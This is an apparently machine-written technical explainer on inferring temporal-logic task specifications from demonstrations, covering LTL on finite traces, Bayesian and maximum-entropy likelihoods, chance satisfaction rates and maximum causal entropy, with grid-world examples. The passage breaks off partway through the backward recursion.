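# Bayesian and maximum-entropy likelihood models for inferring temporal logic tasks from demonstrations

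## What is being inferred, and from what?

In specification inference from demonstrations, a learner receives one or more recordings of someone attempting a task and must infer the task's rule and express it in a formal language. The learner is usually a program that will later control or supervise a robot. Each recording is called a demonstration, or trace, and the rule is called a specification, or formula. Every trace either satisfies the rule or violates it. Such rules are often written in temporal logic, a family of languages for statements about order and time. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, instead explains the recordings by a reward, which assigns a number to each situation. The demonstrator is assumed to be trying to make the total reward large.

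A rule of this kind specifies what counts as doing the task properly, which is different from the skill of doing it. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) give the example of someone who learns a video game from a friend and understands what completes a mission long before they can complete one.

### A robot on coloured tiles

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use a small example that later papers adopted. An agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid. Yellow tiles recharge it, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it. Its task is to reach a yellow tile without touching a red one. If it steps on a blue tile, it must also step on a brown one before going to yellow. The learner sees the grid and the agent's path, and has to infer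 the task from them.

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how a path can reveal a task, using an agent on an eight-by-eight grid. At each move, wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32, whatever it tried to do. The agent tries to go left, slips into the water, visits a brown tile and then continues downward. An observer who knows only that the agent wants to recharge and avoids lava will find the detour to the brown tile odd, because a direct path to a charger was open. The detour makes sense if the task also includes a rule about drying off.

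### The rule as a formula

Formulas are built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. The grid needs four (yellow, red, blue and brown), each true when the agent stands on a tile of that colour. A labelling function maps the raw state to these truth values, and Shah and colleagues assume the learner knows this function beforehand.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) joins propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators that reach across time. Computer scientists first used it for programs that run without end. Demonstrations do end, so the field relies on a version for finite traces, which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, analysed in 2013. Four operators matter here:

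- G ¬red (always): the agent is off the lava now and at every later step.
- F yellow (eventually): the agent stands on a charger now or at some later step.
- X brown (next): there is a further step, and on it the agent stands on a drying tile.
- ¬yellow U brown (until): now or later the agent stands on a drying tile, and at every step before that it is off the chargers.

Only "next" and "until" are basic temporal operators. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step.

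Some formulas have unexpected meanings on finite traces. "Next" is false at the last step because no further step exists. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, give the example of a delivery robot that must charge immediately after every low-battery signal. If the signal comes at the last recorded step, the trace violates the rule whatever else happened. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "always eventually" also changes meaning. On an endless trace, "always eventually yellow" means that the agent returns to a charger again and again, but on a finite one it means only that the trace ends on a charger.

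The whole task is then

F yellow ∧ G ¬red ∧ G(blue → ((¬yellow U brown) ∨ G ¬yellow)).

The last part is the drying rule. Whenever the agent is in the water, it must either keep off the chargers until it has dried, or never recharge again. Without the second option, an agent that recharges first and gets wet on the way home would break the rule. (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write the rule with operators that look backward in time. The two versions agree as long as no tile has two colours.)

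### Why a reward on the current tile will not do

Whether stepping on yellow is right or wrong depends on what the agent did earlier, and no choice of tile rewards can express that dependence. Suppose blue, brown and yellow tiles carry rewards b, n and y, and each step's reward has γ times the weight of the previous step's, with γ between 0 and 1. Consider three-step runs on a grid with enough tiles of each colour to allow any order.

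The run blue, brown, yellow satisfies the task, and the run brown, blue, yellow violates it. The first collects more reward only if b + γn > n + γb, which means b > n. But brown, yellow, blue also satisfies the task, since the agent gets wet only after recharging, while blue, yellow, brown violates it. Ranking those two correctly requires n + γ²b > b + γ²n, which means n > b and contradicts the first condition. Without discounting (γ = 1), the satisfying and violating runs in each pair tie.

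Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved more generally, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends on the present state and action but not on the history. This holds whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. Such tasks can be as ordinary as closing a door after opening it or bringing coffee only on request, two examples from Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi's *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017). Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had already objected in the 1990s, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, that rewards often depend on history.

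An engineer who knows the task can repair the reward by adding memory to the state. The drying rule needs two bits, one for "wet" and one for "has recharged while wet". When the task has to be inferred, the learner isn't told which bits to add. It could keep the entire history, but four moves over ten steps give 4¹⁰ action sequences, slightly over a million, and the number grows exponentially with run length.

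Even for a task that needs no memory, a learned reward can fail when the environment changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles from the grid and learned a reward for "recharge and avoid lava" from demonstrations. With a discount of 0.69, an agent maximising that reward behaved correctly. When they then removed the charger in the top left corner, the same reward led the agent through lava. The formula F yellow ∧ G ¬red would have remained correct on the changed grid. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge, however, that all-or-nothing rules cannot directly express some goals. A trajectory neither satisfies nor violates "run as fast as possible", for example, although "win the race" may produce the same behaviour.

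### Worlds, traces and sets of traces

The usual model of an agent acting under chance is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set of actions A, transition probabilities δ(s, a, s′) for landing in s′ after taking action a in s, and a reward. Here the learner has everything except the reward. On the windy grid, the states are the 64 tiles. Away from the edges, the action "left" moves the agent one tile left with probability 31/32 and one tile down with probability 1/32. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, even when success at the task also depends on earlier states or actions.

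A demonstration of length τ is a sequence of τ state–action pairs, though some methods, such as that of Shah and colleagues, record only the states. A specification is the set of sequences that count as doing the task, φ ⊆ (S × A)^τ. Joining two specifications with "and" means intersecting their sets, and a stricter specification is a smaller set. The formula "true" is the set of all sequences.

A formula is still distinct from the set of traces that satisfy it. If someone moves the lava, a different set of traces satisfies G ¬red, but the formula doesn't change, so it carries over to new grids. Different formulas can also describe the same set, as G ¬red and ¬F red do. This matters when the learner prefers short formulas, because formulas for the same set can differ in length.

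### Bayes' rule for formulas

Let D be the demonstrations and Φ the candidate formulas. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a candidate φ in the light of D:

P(φ | D) = P(D | φ) · P(φ) / Σ P(D | ψ) · P(ψ), where the sum runs over every ψ in Φ.

P(φ) is the prior, the probability of the formula before any demonstration. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues assign lower priors to formulas with longer encodings, which favors simple tasks. P(D | φ) is the likelihood, the probability of these demonstrations if φ were the task. P(φ | D) is the posterior, the probability of the formula given the demonstrations. The formula with the highest posterior is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) formula. Finding it does not require the normalizing sum, because that sum is the same for every candidate. Shah and colleagues instead keep the whole posterior, because its spread indicates how much to trust a verdict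 on a new run.

Bayes' rule cannot be applied without the likelihood P(D | φ), which requires a model of the demonstrator. The model must specify how often a person trying to satisfy φ fails, and which of the many satisfying runs that person tends to choose. The grid's transition probabilities do not specify either.

### Why not simply check which formulas fit?

*What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys a large literature on learning LTL formulas from examples without using probability. In the standard version, the learner receives good and bad traces and looks for the smallest formula that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace violates. Demonstrations typically include no bad traces, so the smallest such formula is "true", which is useless because it fits every demonstration of every task. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference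 from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) points out that inferring rewards has the same problem, since every demonstration is optimal if every state earns zero reward.

One solution is to prefer stricter formulas. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022), the learner seeks a formula within a fixed size limit such that no strictly stronger formula within that limit also fits the examples. Without the limit, the strictest formula just lists the recorded runs and forbids everything else. Even with the limit, the formula can include a habit that all the demonstrators happen to share, such as a first move north.

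A strict consistency check also rejects the correct formula if the demonstrator makes a single mistake. The demonstrator's competence is the probability that one run satisfies the correct formula. At a competence of 0.95, the chance that twenty independent runs all satisfy it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The check therefore rejects the correct formula in nearly two-thirds of cases, while always accepting the trivial formula "true".

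An obvious response is to tolerate some misfits. Neider and Roy describe methods that minimise the fraction of misclassified traces, and others accept any formula whose fraction stays below a threshold. This helps when the data include bad traces as well as good ones. With only good traces, the formula "true" misclassifies nothing, so these methods can again return it. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, note that existing learners usually treat the traces as accurate and allow at most for wrong labels. Their own method lets each recorded trace differ from the real one in up to k truth values, so if a sensor missed the brown tile, a single correction restores it. This is a sensible way to handle faulty recording, but someone has to know k, and a robot that really was blown into the lava needs a different kind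 of allowance because its recording is correct.

Requiring a strict formula rules out "true", which permits every run, but it also means that a single mistake in a demonstration can eliminate the correct formula. Tolerating violations solves the second problem but brings back the first. A likelihood can handle both by favouring narrower formulas while keeping the penalty for a violation finite. Suppose a demonstrator picks uniformly at random among the runs that the task permits. A formula that permits 10 runs gives each of them probability 1/10, and one that permits 1,000 gives each 1/1,000. After three demonstrations that fit both formulas, the narrower one has a likelihood a million times higher. This preference for narrower formulas is called the size principle. The violation penalty is finite because the model gives forbidden runs a small probability instead of none.

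Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia show that the combination can work. They scored eight formulas on six unlabelled runs of the recharging task. One run failed because the agent kept slipping and could not dry off within ten steps, so a consistency check would have rejected the correct formula. Their likelihood model ranked it first, with a log-likelihood 27 above that of the trivial formula "true". The runner-up, which omits the lava rule, was 15 above. The gap of 12 means the runs are about 160,000 times as likely under the correct formula as under the runner-up, so only an extreme prior could reverse the order. However, eight hand-picked candidates are a mild test, and the model of the grid already includes the kind of slipping that caused the failure.

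Three families of likelihood implement this idea. Maximum-entropy models assume as little as possible about the demonstrator beyond how often the runs satisfy the formula, so a formula scores higher when the runs satisfy it more often than random actions would, and a run that violates it still has some probability. The clause-count likelihood of Shah and colleagues needs no model of the world. It raises a formula's score for each separate requirement in it that the demonstrations meet, and assigns a small fixed weight to a run that violates the formula. Scores based on signal temporal logic (STL), which handles real-valued signals such as speed or distance, use robustness, the margin by which a signal satisfies or violates a formula. A tight threshold can therefore score higher than a loose one, and a near miss can be penalised less than a gross violation.

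## How does maximum entropy give a formula a likelihood?

The maximum-entropy likelihood of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues depends on two numbers for each formula. The competence, p, is the probability that the demonstrator satisfies the formula in one run. The chance satisfaction rate, q, is the probability that an agent choosing every action uniformly at random would satisfy it. A formula explains the demonstrations well when p is far above q, because an agent acting at random would rarely recharge, avoid the lava and dry off in the right order.

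### The least committed demonstrator

Suppose an agent makes two moves on a grid without wind. Each move can go in four directions, so there are 16 possible runs. Suppose 4 of them satisfy the formula and the demonstrator succeeds 90 percent of the time. This success rate doesn't determine the probability of each run, because the demonstrator might always choose the same successful run or might vary.

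*Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (Jaynes, 1957) proposes that in such cases we choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit what is known, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The entropy of a distribution P is −Σ P ln P, which is high when the probability is spread widely. If the 90 percent is spread evenly over the four successes and the other 10 percent evenly over the twelve failures, the entropy is 1.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one success has the whole 90 percent instead, the entropy is 0.57 nats. The rule therefore gives each success a probability of 0.225 and each failure about 0.008.

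In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied this rule to inferring rewards. They described each path by features, such as its miles of each type of road and its number of left turns, and required the model's paths to match the demonstrated paths' features on average. Among the distributions that meet this requirement, the one with the highest entropy gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, at least when actions have deterministic outcomes. They fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Its most likely routes shared about 79 percent of their length with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72 percent for a model that always predicts the fastest route.

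Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues replaced all these features with one feature, which is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. With a single binary feature, finding the weight no longer requires a numerical search.

### From two constraints to a closed form

Here φ(ξ) denotes that feature of a trace ξ, and w(ξ) is the product of the transition probabilities along the trace. If transitions are deterministic, every possible trace has w = 1. On the windy grid, a run of ten sideways moves in which the wind acts once has w = (1/32) · (31/32)⁹, or about 0.023.

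The model must meet two constraints. The probabilities of all traces sum to 1, and those of the satisfying traces sum to p. Among the distributions that meet both, the model takes the one that minimises

Σ P(ξ) ln(P(ξ) / w(ξ)).

When every w is 1, this is the same as maximising entropy. In a world with chance, it keeps the distribution as close to the world's own randomness as the constraints allow. Snoswell, Singh and Ye gave this version of the argument in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) because they considered the original derivation for worlds with chance heuristic. For this step, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues refer readers to Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), which derives the same form differently.

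Give the two constraints the multipliers μ and λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero yields ln P(ξ) − ln w(ξ) + 1 − μ − λφ(ξ) = 0, and therefore

P(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Satisfying traces gain a factor of e^λ, and violating traces gain nothing.

It remains to find λ and Z. Let W₁ be the sum of w over the satisfying traces and W₀ the sum over the violating ones. The satisfying traces must have total probability p and the others 1 − p:

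e^λ · W₁ / Z = p and W₀ / Z = 1 − p.

A satisfying trace thus has probability w(ξ) · p / W₁, and a violating one w(ξ) · (1 − p) / W₀. An agent that acts at random produces the trace ξ with probability u(ξ) = w(ξ) / (W₁ + W₀), and its chance of satisfying the formula is q = W₁ / (W₁ + W₀). Substituting these gives the likelihood:

- if ξ satisfies φ, P(ξ | φ) = u(ξ) · p / q
- if ξ violates φ, P(ξ | φ) = u(ξ) · (1 − p) / (1 − q)

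In the two-move example, u is 1/16 for every run and q is 0.25, so each successful run has probability 1/16 · 0.9/0.25 = 0.225, as before. The thesis *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) adds that λ is the log-odds of p minus the log-odds of q, which is ln 27, or about 3.3, in this example. It falls to zero when the demonstrator does no better than chance.

In the resulting model, the demonstrator satisfies the formula with probability p. A successful run is drawn from the runs a random agent would produce that satisfy the formula, and a failed run from those that violate it. The model does not favour a short successful run over a rambling one, or distinguish a near miss from a run that went wrong at the first step. If actions have random outcomes, the factor e^λ also makes lucky outcomes more probable than they really are. Maximum causal entropy corrects this fault.

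In a deterministic environment, q is the fraction of all runs that satisfy the formula. The factor p/q is then the size principle, modified to leave some probability for runs that violate the formula.

### Several demonstrations

Suppose N of n independent demonstrations satisfy φ. Their log-likelihood is

ln P(D | φ) = C + N ln(p/q) + (n − N) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

C is the log-probability that a random agent would have produced these runs. It is the same for every formula, so it does not affect comparisons between formulas.

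The learner does not know p. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate it separately for each formula, as the fraction N/n of the demonstrations that satisfy it. Vazquez-Chanlatte recommends this estimate when there are many demonstrations and a value set by hand when there are few. (A learner can also average over the possible values.) Substituting p = N/n turns the log-likelihood into

C + n · KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

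This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins, the first landing heads with probability p and the second with probability q. It measures how much evidence a toss of the first coin gives, on average, that the coin is not the second. It is zero when p = q and grows as p and q move apart.

The second term, n · KL(p ‖ q), is the formula's score. The formula "true" scores zero because both the demonstrator and a random agent always satisfy it. If all five of five runs satisfy a formula that a random agent satisfies with probability 0.4, the formula scores 5 ln(1/0.4) = 4.58. This is the negative natural logarithm of 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, which is the probability that a random agent would satisfy the formula in all five runs. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that, in general, the score measures how untypical the demonstrations would be of random behaviour.

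*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) turns the same comparison into something close to a significance test. The method infers rules about how people pack boxes, such as "every orange touches another orange to the north or south". It lists rules that all the demonstrations satisfy, then places the objects at random many times to estimate how often each rule would hold by chance. It keeps a rule if the probability that every demonstration satisfied it unintentionally is below 0.05. This is simpler than ranking whole formulas, but it excludes any rule that even one demonstration violates.

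### Why the demonstrator must beat chance

Estimating p from the data has the awkward side effect of giving a formula φ and its negation ¬φ the same score. If N of n runs satisfy φ, then n − N satisfy ¬φ, so the estimated competence for ¬φ is 1 − p and its chance rate is 1 − q. Replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q doesn't change the divergence between the two Bernoulli distributions, so the scores are equal.

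Suppose all five runs avoid the lava, and a random agent would avoid it 40 percent of the time. "Avoid the lava" then scores 4.58. "Touch the lava" gets the same score, with a chance rate of 0.6 and an estimated competence of zero. Under this second formula, the demonstrator was trying to touch the lava and did worse than a random agent would.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the demonstrator is at least as good as random. Any formula with p < q gets a posterior of zero, and the rest start with equal priors. When φ beats chance, ¬φ falls below it, so only one of the two survives. (If p = q, both score zero and the runs are no evidence either way.)

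The assumption is plausible for a demonstrator who is trying, but it is harsh when competence is estimated from only a few runs. Suppose the lava covers a single remote tile and a random agent avoids it in 90 percent of runs. If one of five demonstrations touches it, the estimated competence is 0.8, and the model discards "avoid the lava". Yet a demonstrator who really avoids lava 95 percent of the time has a 23 percent chance of at least one such failure in five runs. Fixing the competence at 0.95 by hand would be gentler, because the formula would then score −0.48, slightly below "true". Each further clean run would add only about 0.05, so it would take nine to lift the score above zero. The negation would score −9.31, so it would no longer tie with the formula.

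### Five runs, two formulas

A strict formula, such as "recharge without touching lava", might have a chance rate of 0.1, and a loose one, such as "do not touch lava", a chance rate of 0.4. The divergence formula gives the scores below, in nats.

| Runs that satisfy the formula | Strict (q = 0.1) | Loose (q = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 11.51 | 4.58 |
| 4 of 5 | 6.81 | 1.67 |
| 3 of 5 | 3.75 | 0.41 |
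| 2 of 5 | 1.56 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.22 | excluded |
| 0 of 5 | excluded | excluded |

Suppose all five runs stay off the lava but one ends before the agent reaches a charger. All five runs satisfy the loose formula, which scores 4.58. Four satisfy the strict formula, which scores 5 · (0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln(2/9)) = 6.81. With equal priors, the strict formula is about nine times as probable as the loose one, even though a consistency check would reject it. If a second run also fails to recharge, the strict formula's score drops to 3.75, and the loose formula becomes a little over twice as probable as the strict one.

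The learner is not told that a run failed, or which one. Each formula divides the runs into successes and failures in its own way, and the score depends on how surprising that division would be under random actions. The violation penalty therefore varies. For the strict formula, the first failure lowers the score by 4.70 nats, the second by 3.06 and the third by 2.20.

The strict formula has a higher likelihood than a loose formula that every run satisfies, as long as the strict formula's success rate stays above about 66 percent. That threshold depends on the two formulas' chance rates, not on the number of runs. More runs at the same success rates only widen the gap between the two likelihoods.

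Stricter formulas have a lower threshold, so the model's tolerance of violations can become a weakness. A formula with a chance rate of 0.01 needs a success rate of only about 34 percent to beat the same loose formula. If two of the five runs satisfy it, it scores 5.88 and wins, even though the other three violate it. This result is right if the task is very hard and the demonstrator is poor at it, but wrong if the two runs just happen to share an irrelevant pattern. A learner who tries enough strict formulas will find such patterns.

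Vazquez-Chanlatte gives a related warning. If the same demonstrations satisfy two formulas and one formula permits a subset of what the other permits, the narrower one always scores higher. At the extreme, a formula that only lists the five demonstrations, each a different ten-move run on a grid without wind, has a chance rate of 5/4¹⁰ and scores about 61 nats, far above any sensible task. The likelihood alone cannot prevent this, but a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a formula's description can. Spelling out five runs of ten moves takes 5 ln 4¹⁰, or about 69 nats, which is more than the list gains. The alternative is to choose the candidates by hand and leave such formulas out.

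### Where the chance rate comes from

Checking whether a recorded run satisfies a formula is quick, but the chance rate is harder to compute because it depends on every run that could have happened. The simplest method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which an agent acts at random over many runs and we count how often it satisfies the formula. With 1,000 simulated runs and a true rate of 0.1, the standard error is a little under 0.01.

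That is accurate enough for loose formulas. But for a formula with a chance rate of one in 100,000, a thousand runs will almost certainly contain no success, and an estimate of zero makes the score infinite. Smaller errors can also change the ranking. If the learner estimated the strict formula's chance rate as 0.2 when it is really 0.1, the formula's score with four successes would fall from 6.81 to 4.16, and the loose formula would score higher. Cuellar and colleagues avoid infinite scores by keeping the estimated rate for a single object at or above 0.01, but this understates the evidence for very specific rules.

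*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a way to estimate the probability of rarer events in a related model for robot tasks. Few of the efficient ways to put a mug on a coaster may also keep the mug upright, and a direct comparison between a weak task and a very specific one may find almost no overlap. The method adds requirements one at a time, estimates what fraction of the executions of each weaker task also meet the next requirement, and multiplies the fractions. If each of three requirements kept one in a hundred of the remaining executions, the estimated rate would be one in a million, but no single step would have to estimate a rate below one in a hundred. The result is still an approximation that depends on how the planner generates its executions.

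Exact methods count instead of sampling. They encode each action as bits and add fair coin flips to represent the wind (a probability of 1/32 takes five flips). The chance rate is then the fraction of bit strings that lead to a satisfying run. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues computed this fraction with binary decision diagrams, which store a true-or-false function compactly by merging parts that behave identically. They first ran a Monte Carlo simulation for a rough estimate. The exact calculation then took 0.4 seconds per formula on average.

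In general, however, the problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical puzzle. If each action sets one switch to on or off, and the formula states a complicated condition on the switches, then the chance rate multiplied by the number of possible combinations of switch settings is the number of combinations that meet the condition. No known algorithm can count these efficiently in every case. Approximate counters such as ApproxMC, which *State Space Estimation for DPOR-based Model Checkers* (2025) discusses, run in randomised polynomial time only if they can call a solver for another hard problem, finding a single solution.

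Long formulas are a bigger obstacle than long runs. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many memory states that accepts or rejects a sequence, can keep track of the task. The recharging task needs five states, one for failure and four for whether the agent has recharged and whether it is wet. On 64 tiles, this makes 320 combinations of tile and memory state. A program can update the probabilities of these combinations one step at a time, so the work grows linearly with the length of the run. But a long formula may need an enormous automaton. *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic* (2014) describes the same pattern in a related counting problem for endless runs, where the running time is linear in the size of the runs and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Specifications are usually short, so this growth is often acceptable.

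The chance rate depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the demonstrator. If a modeller lists "north" as two separate but identical actions, a random agent goes north two times in five instead of one in four, and the scores change. The rate also depends on run length. If a random agent has a 0.9 chance of avoiding lava at each step, it survives ten steps with probability 0.35 and twenty with probability 0.12, so avoiding lava throughout counts for more in longer demonstrations.

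### Was the reward to blame for the lava?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues presented their likelihood as an alternative to learning Markovian rewards, and their main example of how such rewards fail is the agent that walked through lava after one charger disappeared. A small calculation with invented distances shows how this can happen. Suppose that reaching a charger gives a reward of 1, touching lava gives a penalty of r, and the discount is 0.69 per step. The discounted reward is 0.69⁴, or 0.23, for a charger four steps away and only 0.05 for one eight steps away. While there is a safe charger four steps away, any positive r keeps the agent off the lava, because the lava route is no shorter. Once that charger is removed, the agent must choose between a safe route of eight steps and a four-step route whose second step is lava. It takes the lava route whenever r is below about 0.37, and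 its behaviour on the first grid can't show whether r is that low, because any positive r produces the same behaviour there.

An all-or-nothing reward removes that trade-off. A discount of 0.69 is equivalent to a 31 percent chance that the episode ends at each step. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for satisfying "recharge and never touch lava" can expect 0.05 from the long route and 0 from the short one, so it takes the long route. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that a different discount could also have prevented the failure, but someone would have had to notice the problem and change the discount.

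An obvious objection is that the description of the state is at fault. If the state includes one bit that records whether the agent has touched lava, a Markovian reward can handle both grids by rewarding recharging only while that bit is off. Vazquez-Chanlatte agrees that, in general, adding the memory state of a formula's automaton to the state of the world makes the all-or-nothing reward Markovian. For a known task, this takes little computation, judging by the 320 combinations above.

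As with the drying rule, when the task is unknown, only the full history is sure to be enough. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia reduce the storage this requires by merging histories whose differences no longer matter to the formula. The merged diagram grows only linearly with the length of the run, although it also grows with the number of world states and automaton states. Their method therefore also uses a richer state. A richer state lets rewards express these tasks, but it does not remove the problem of inference, because finding a reward with exactly the right memory, given only for success, is equivalent to finding the formula.

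Formulas have a more practical advantage when a task has several parts. Adding two learned rewards requires deciding their relative size, whereas two formulas can be joined with "and". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this with a robot that already had the rule "recharge and avoid lava". From five unlabelled demonstrations, their program picked the drying rule out of 930 candidates, and the combined formula specified the full task.

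The test is encouraging but small. One conference reviewer complained that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' first submission claimed that learned rewards would lead to unsafe behaviour without showing the experiments, and raised the score after they supplied most of the missing details. Another called the problem toy-sized and pointed out that the result depends heavily on how the list of candidate rules is chosen. That objection still applies to the published test, where the list included the correct rule from the start.

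## What changes when actions can go wrong by chance?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia pointed out in 2020 that, when actions have random outcomes, the earlier closed-form likelihood of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrongly treats good luck as something the demonstrator can choose. On the windy grid, the older model underestimates the chance of a slip, so it does not predict that the agent will correct its course after one. They consider the model sound only if outcomes are certain or the agent fixes all its moves in advance.

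Even when slips are rare, the chance of at least one grows with the number of moves. If each move has a 1/32 chance of a slip, the chance of at least one is 27 percent over ten moves and 38 percent over fifteen.

### One gamble, two predictions

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. A risky action satisfies the formula half the time, and the alternative never does. Let λ, the weight on satisfying the formula, be 3. The older model multiplies the natural weight of each satisfying trace by e³, which is about 20.1:

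- risky action, success: 0.5 · 20.1 = 10.04
- risky action, failure: 0.5
- alternative: 1

The total is 11.54, and the two risky traces make up 10.54 of it, so the risky action has a probability of 0.91 under the model. Success accounts for 10.04 of that 10.54, so under the model, the action succeeds 95 percent of the time, although its true success rate is 50 percent.

The causal model first averages over outcomes, so the risky action is worth 0.5 · 3 = 1.5 and the alternative is worth 0. Their probabilities are proportional to e^1.5 and e⁰, which gives the risky action a probability of 0.82. Once taken, the risky action still succeeds with probability 0.5.

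Levine attributes the optimism to how the older model values an action. The model takes the logarithm of the average exponential of the outcome values, so one very good outcome can dominate. Here that gives ln(0.5e³ + 0.5) = 2.36 instead of the expected value of 1.5. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent "implicitly assumes it can influence the dynamics". Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a "log cost" for a lucky outcome. For a fair coin, this is ln 2, or 0.69, regardless of the size of the reward. The older model gives the successful risky trace a probability of 0.87, but no policy can produce a trace more often than its least likely transition allows, which here is 0.5.

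In this example, both models agree that the agent prefers the risky action, but with two moves they can disagree about that too. Suppose the agent first chooses between an icy ledge and a path, and then moves in one of four directions. The ledge leads to a charger half the time and into lava the other half, whatever the second move is. The path leads to a charger only if the second move is north. A competent agent would take the path and go north, which always gets it to a charger.

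With λ = 10, the causal model predicts the path with a probability of 0.97. The older model predicts the ledge with a probability of two-thirds, and raising λ further doesn't help. Its prediction depends on how often an agent that moves at random afterwards would succeed, which is half the time on the ledge and a quarter of the time on the path. A learner using the older model would therefore assign a probability of only one-third to a careful demonstrator's choice of the path, even under the correct formula.

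### Choices that cannot depend on the future

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's remedy comes from work on rewards by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. An agent sees the present state before it acts, but it sees the outcome only afterwards. The probability of an action may therefore depend on earlier states and actions, but not on later states. The causal entropy of a sequence of actions A, given the states S, is

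H(A ‖ S) = E[ −Σ ln P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ],

where the sum runs over the time steps. Ordinary conditional entropy would instead condition every action on the complete sequence of states, including those still to come. Extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average, so causal entropy is never smaller than ordinary conditional entropy. Vazquez-Chanlatte compares the two to describing a race as it happens and describing it with hindsight.

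Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trace is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the world's transitions. Maximising the sum would make the modelled agent favour actions with unpredictable results. The closed-form likelihood avoids this bias by comparing each trace's probability with its natural weight w(ξ), the product of the transition probabilities along it. But the distribution over traces can still imply transition probabilities that differ from the true ones, such as different odds for the wind.

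The causal model keeps the transition probabilities at their true values, so every trace ξ must have the probability w(ξ) multiplied by the probabilities of the actions the agent chose. Under this condition, the quantity that the older model minimises, Σ P(ξ) ln(P(ξ)/w(ξ)), equals the negative of the causal entropy. The two models therefore optimise the same quantity, but only the causal model imposes the condition. If actions have no chance outcomes, the condition has no effect and the models are the same.

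Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss of any way of predicting the actions. Log-loss is the average surprise at what the agent does, and the worst case is over all demonstrators who act in the same world and match the same statistics. The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and the statistics.

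They tried the method on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy 100-step flights by a pilot program trying to hover. The controller they derived from the learned costs did at least as well as the demonstrations. A rival method looked for costs that would make the flights optimal, and its controller performed poorly because no such costs existed. The comparison supports allowing for mistakes in the demonstrations, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of causal over ordinary entropy.

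### Working backwards from the last move

For specifications, the only statistic to match is the probability of satisfying the formula. The modelled policy is therefore the one with the highest causal entropy among those that satisfy the formula with probability p, the demonstrator's competence. As in the older model, a multiplier λ enforces this constraint, so the policy maximises causal entropy plus λ times the success probability.

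The last choice is the easiest to solve. If action a has value Q(a), the agent's probabilities π(a) should maximise

Σ π(a) · (Q(a) − ln π(a)).

If we set the derivative to zero and require the probabilities to sum to 1, we find that π(a) is proportional to exp Q(a). The maximum is then ln Σ exp Q(a). We take this as the value of reaching that choice and can use it to repeat the calculation one step earlier.

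Because the formula may depend on anything that has happened, the values belong to histories rather than tiles. A history h contains all the states and actions so far, and s is its last state. The recursion has three rules:

- At the end of the run, V(h) = λ if h satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise.
- Before a chance event, Q(h, a) = Σ δ(s, a, s′) · V(h, a, s′), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.
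- Before a choice, V(h) = ln Σ exp Q(h, a), where the sum runs over the actions.

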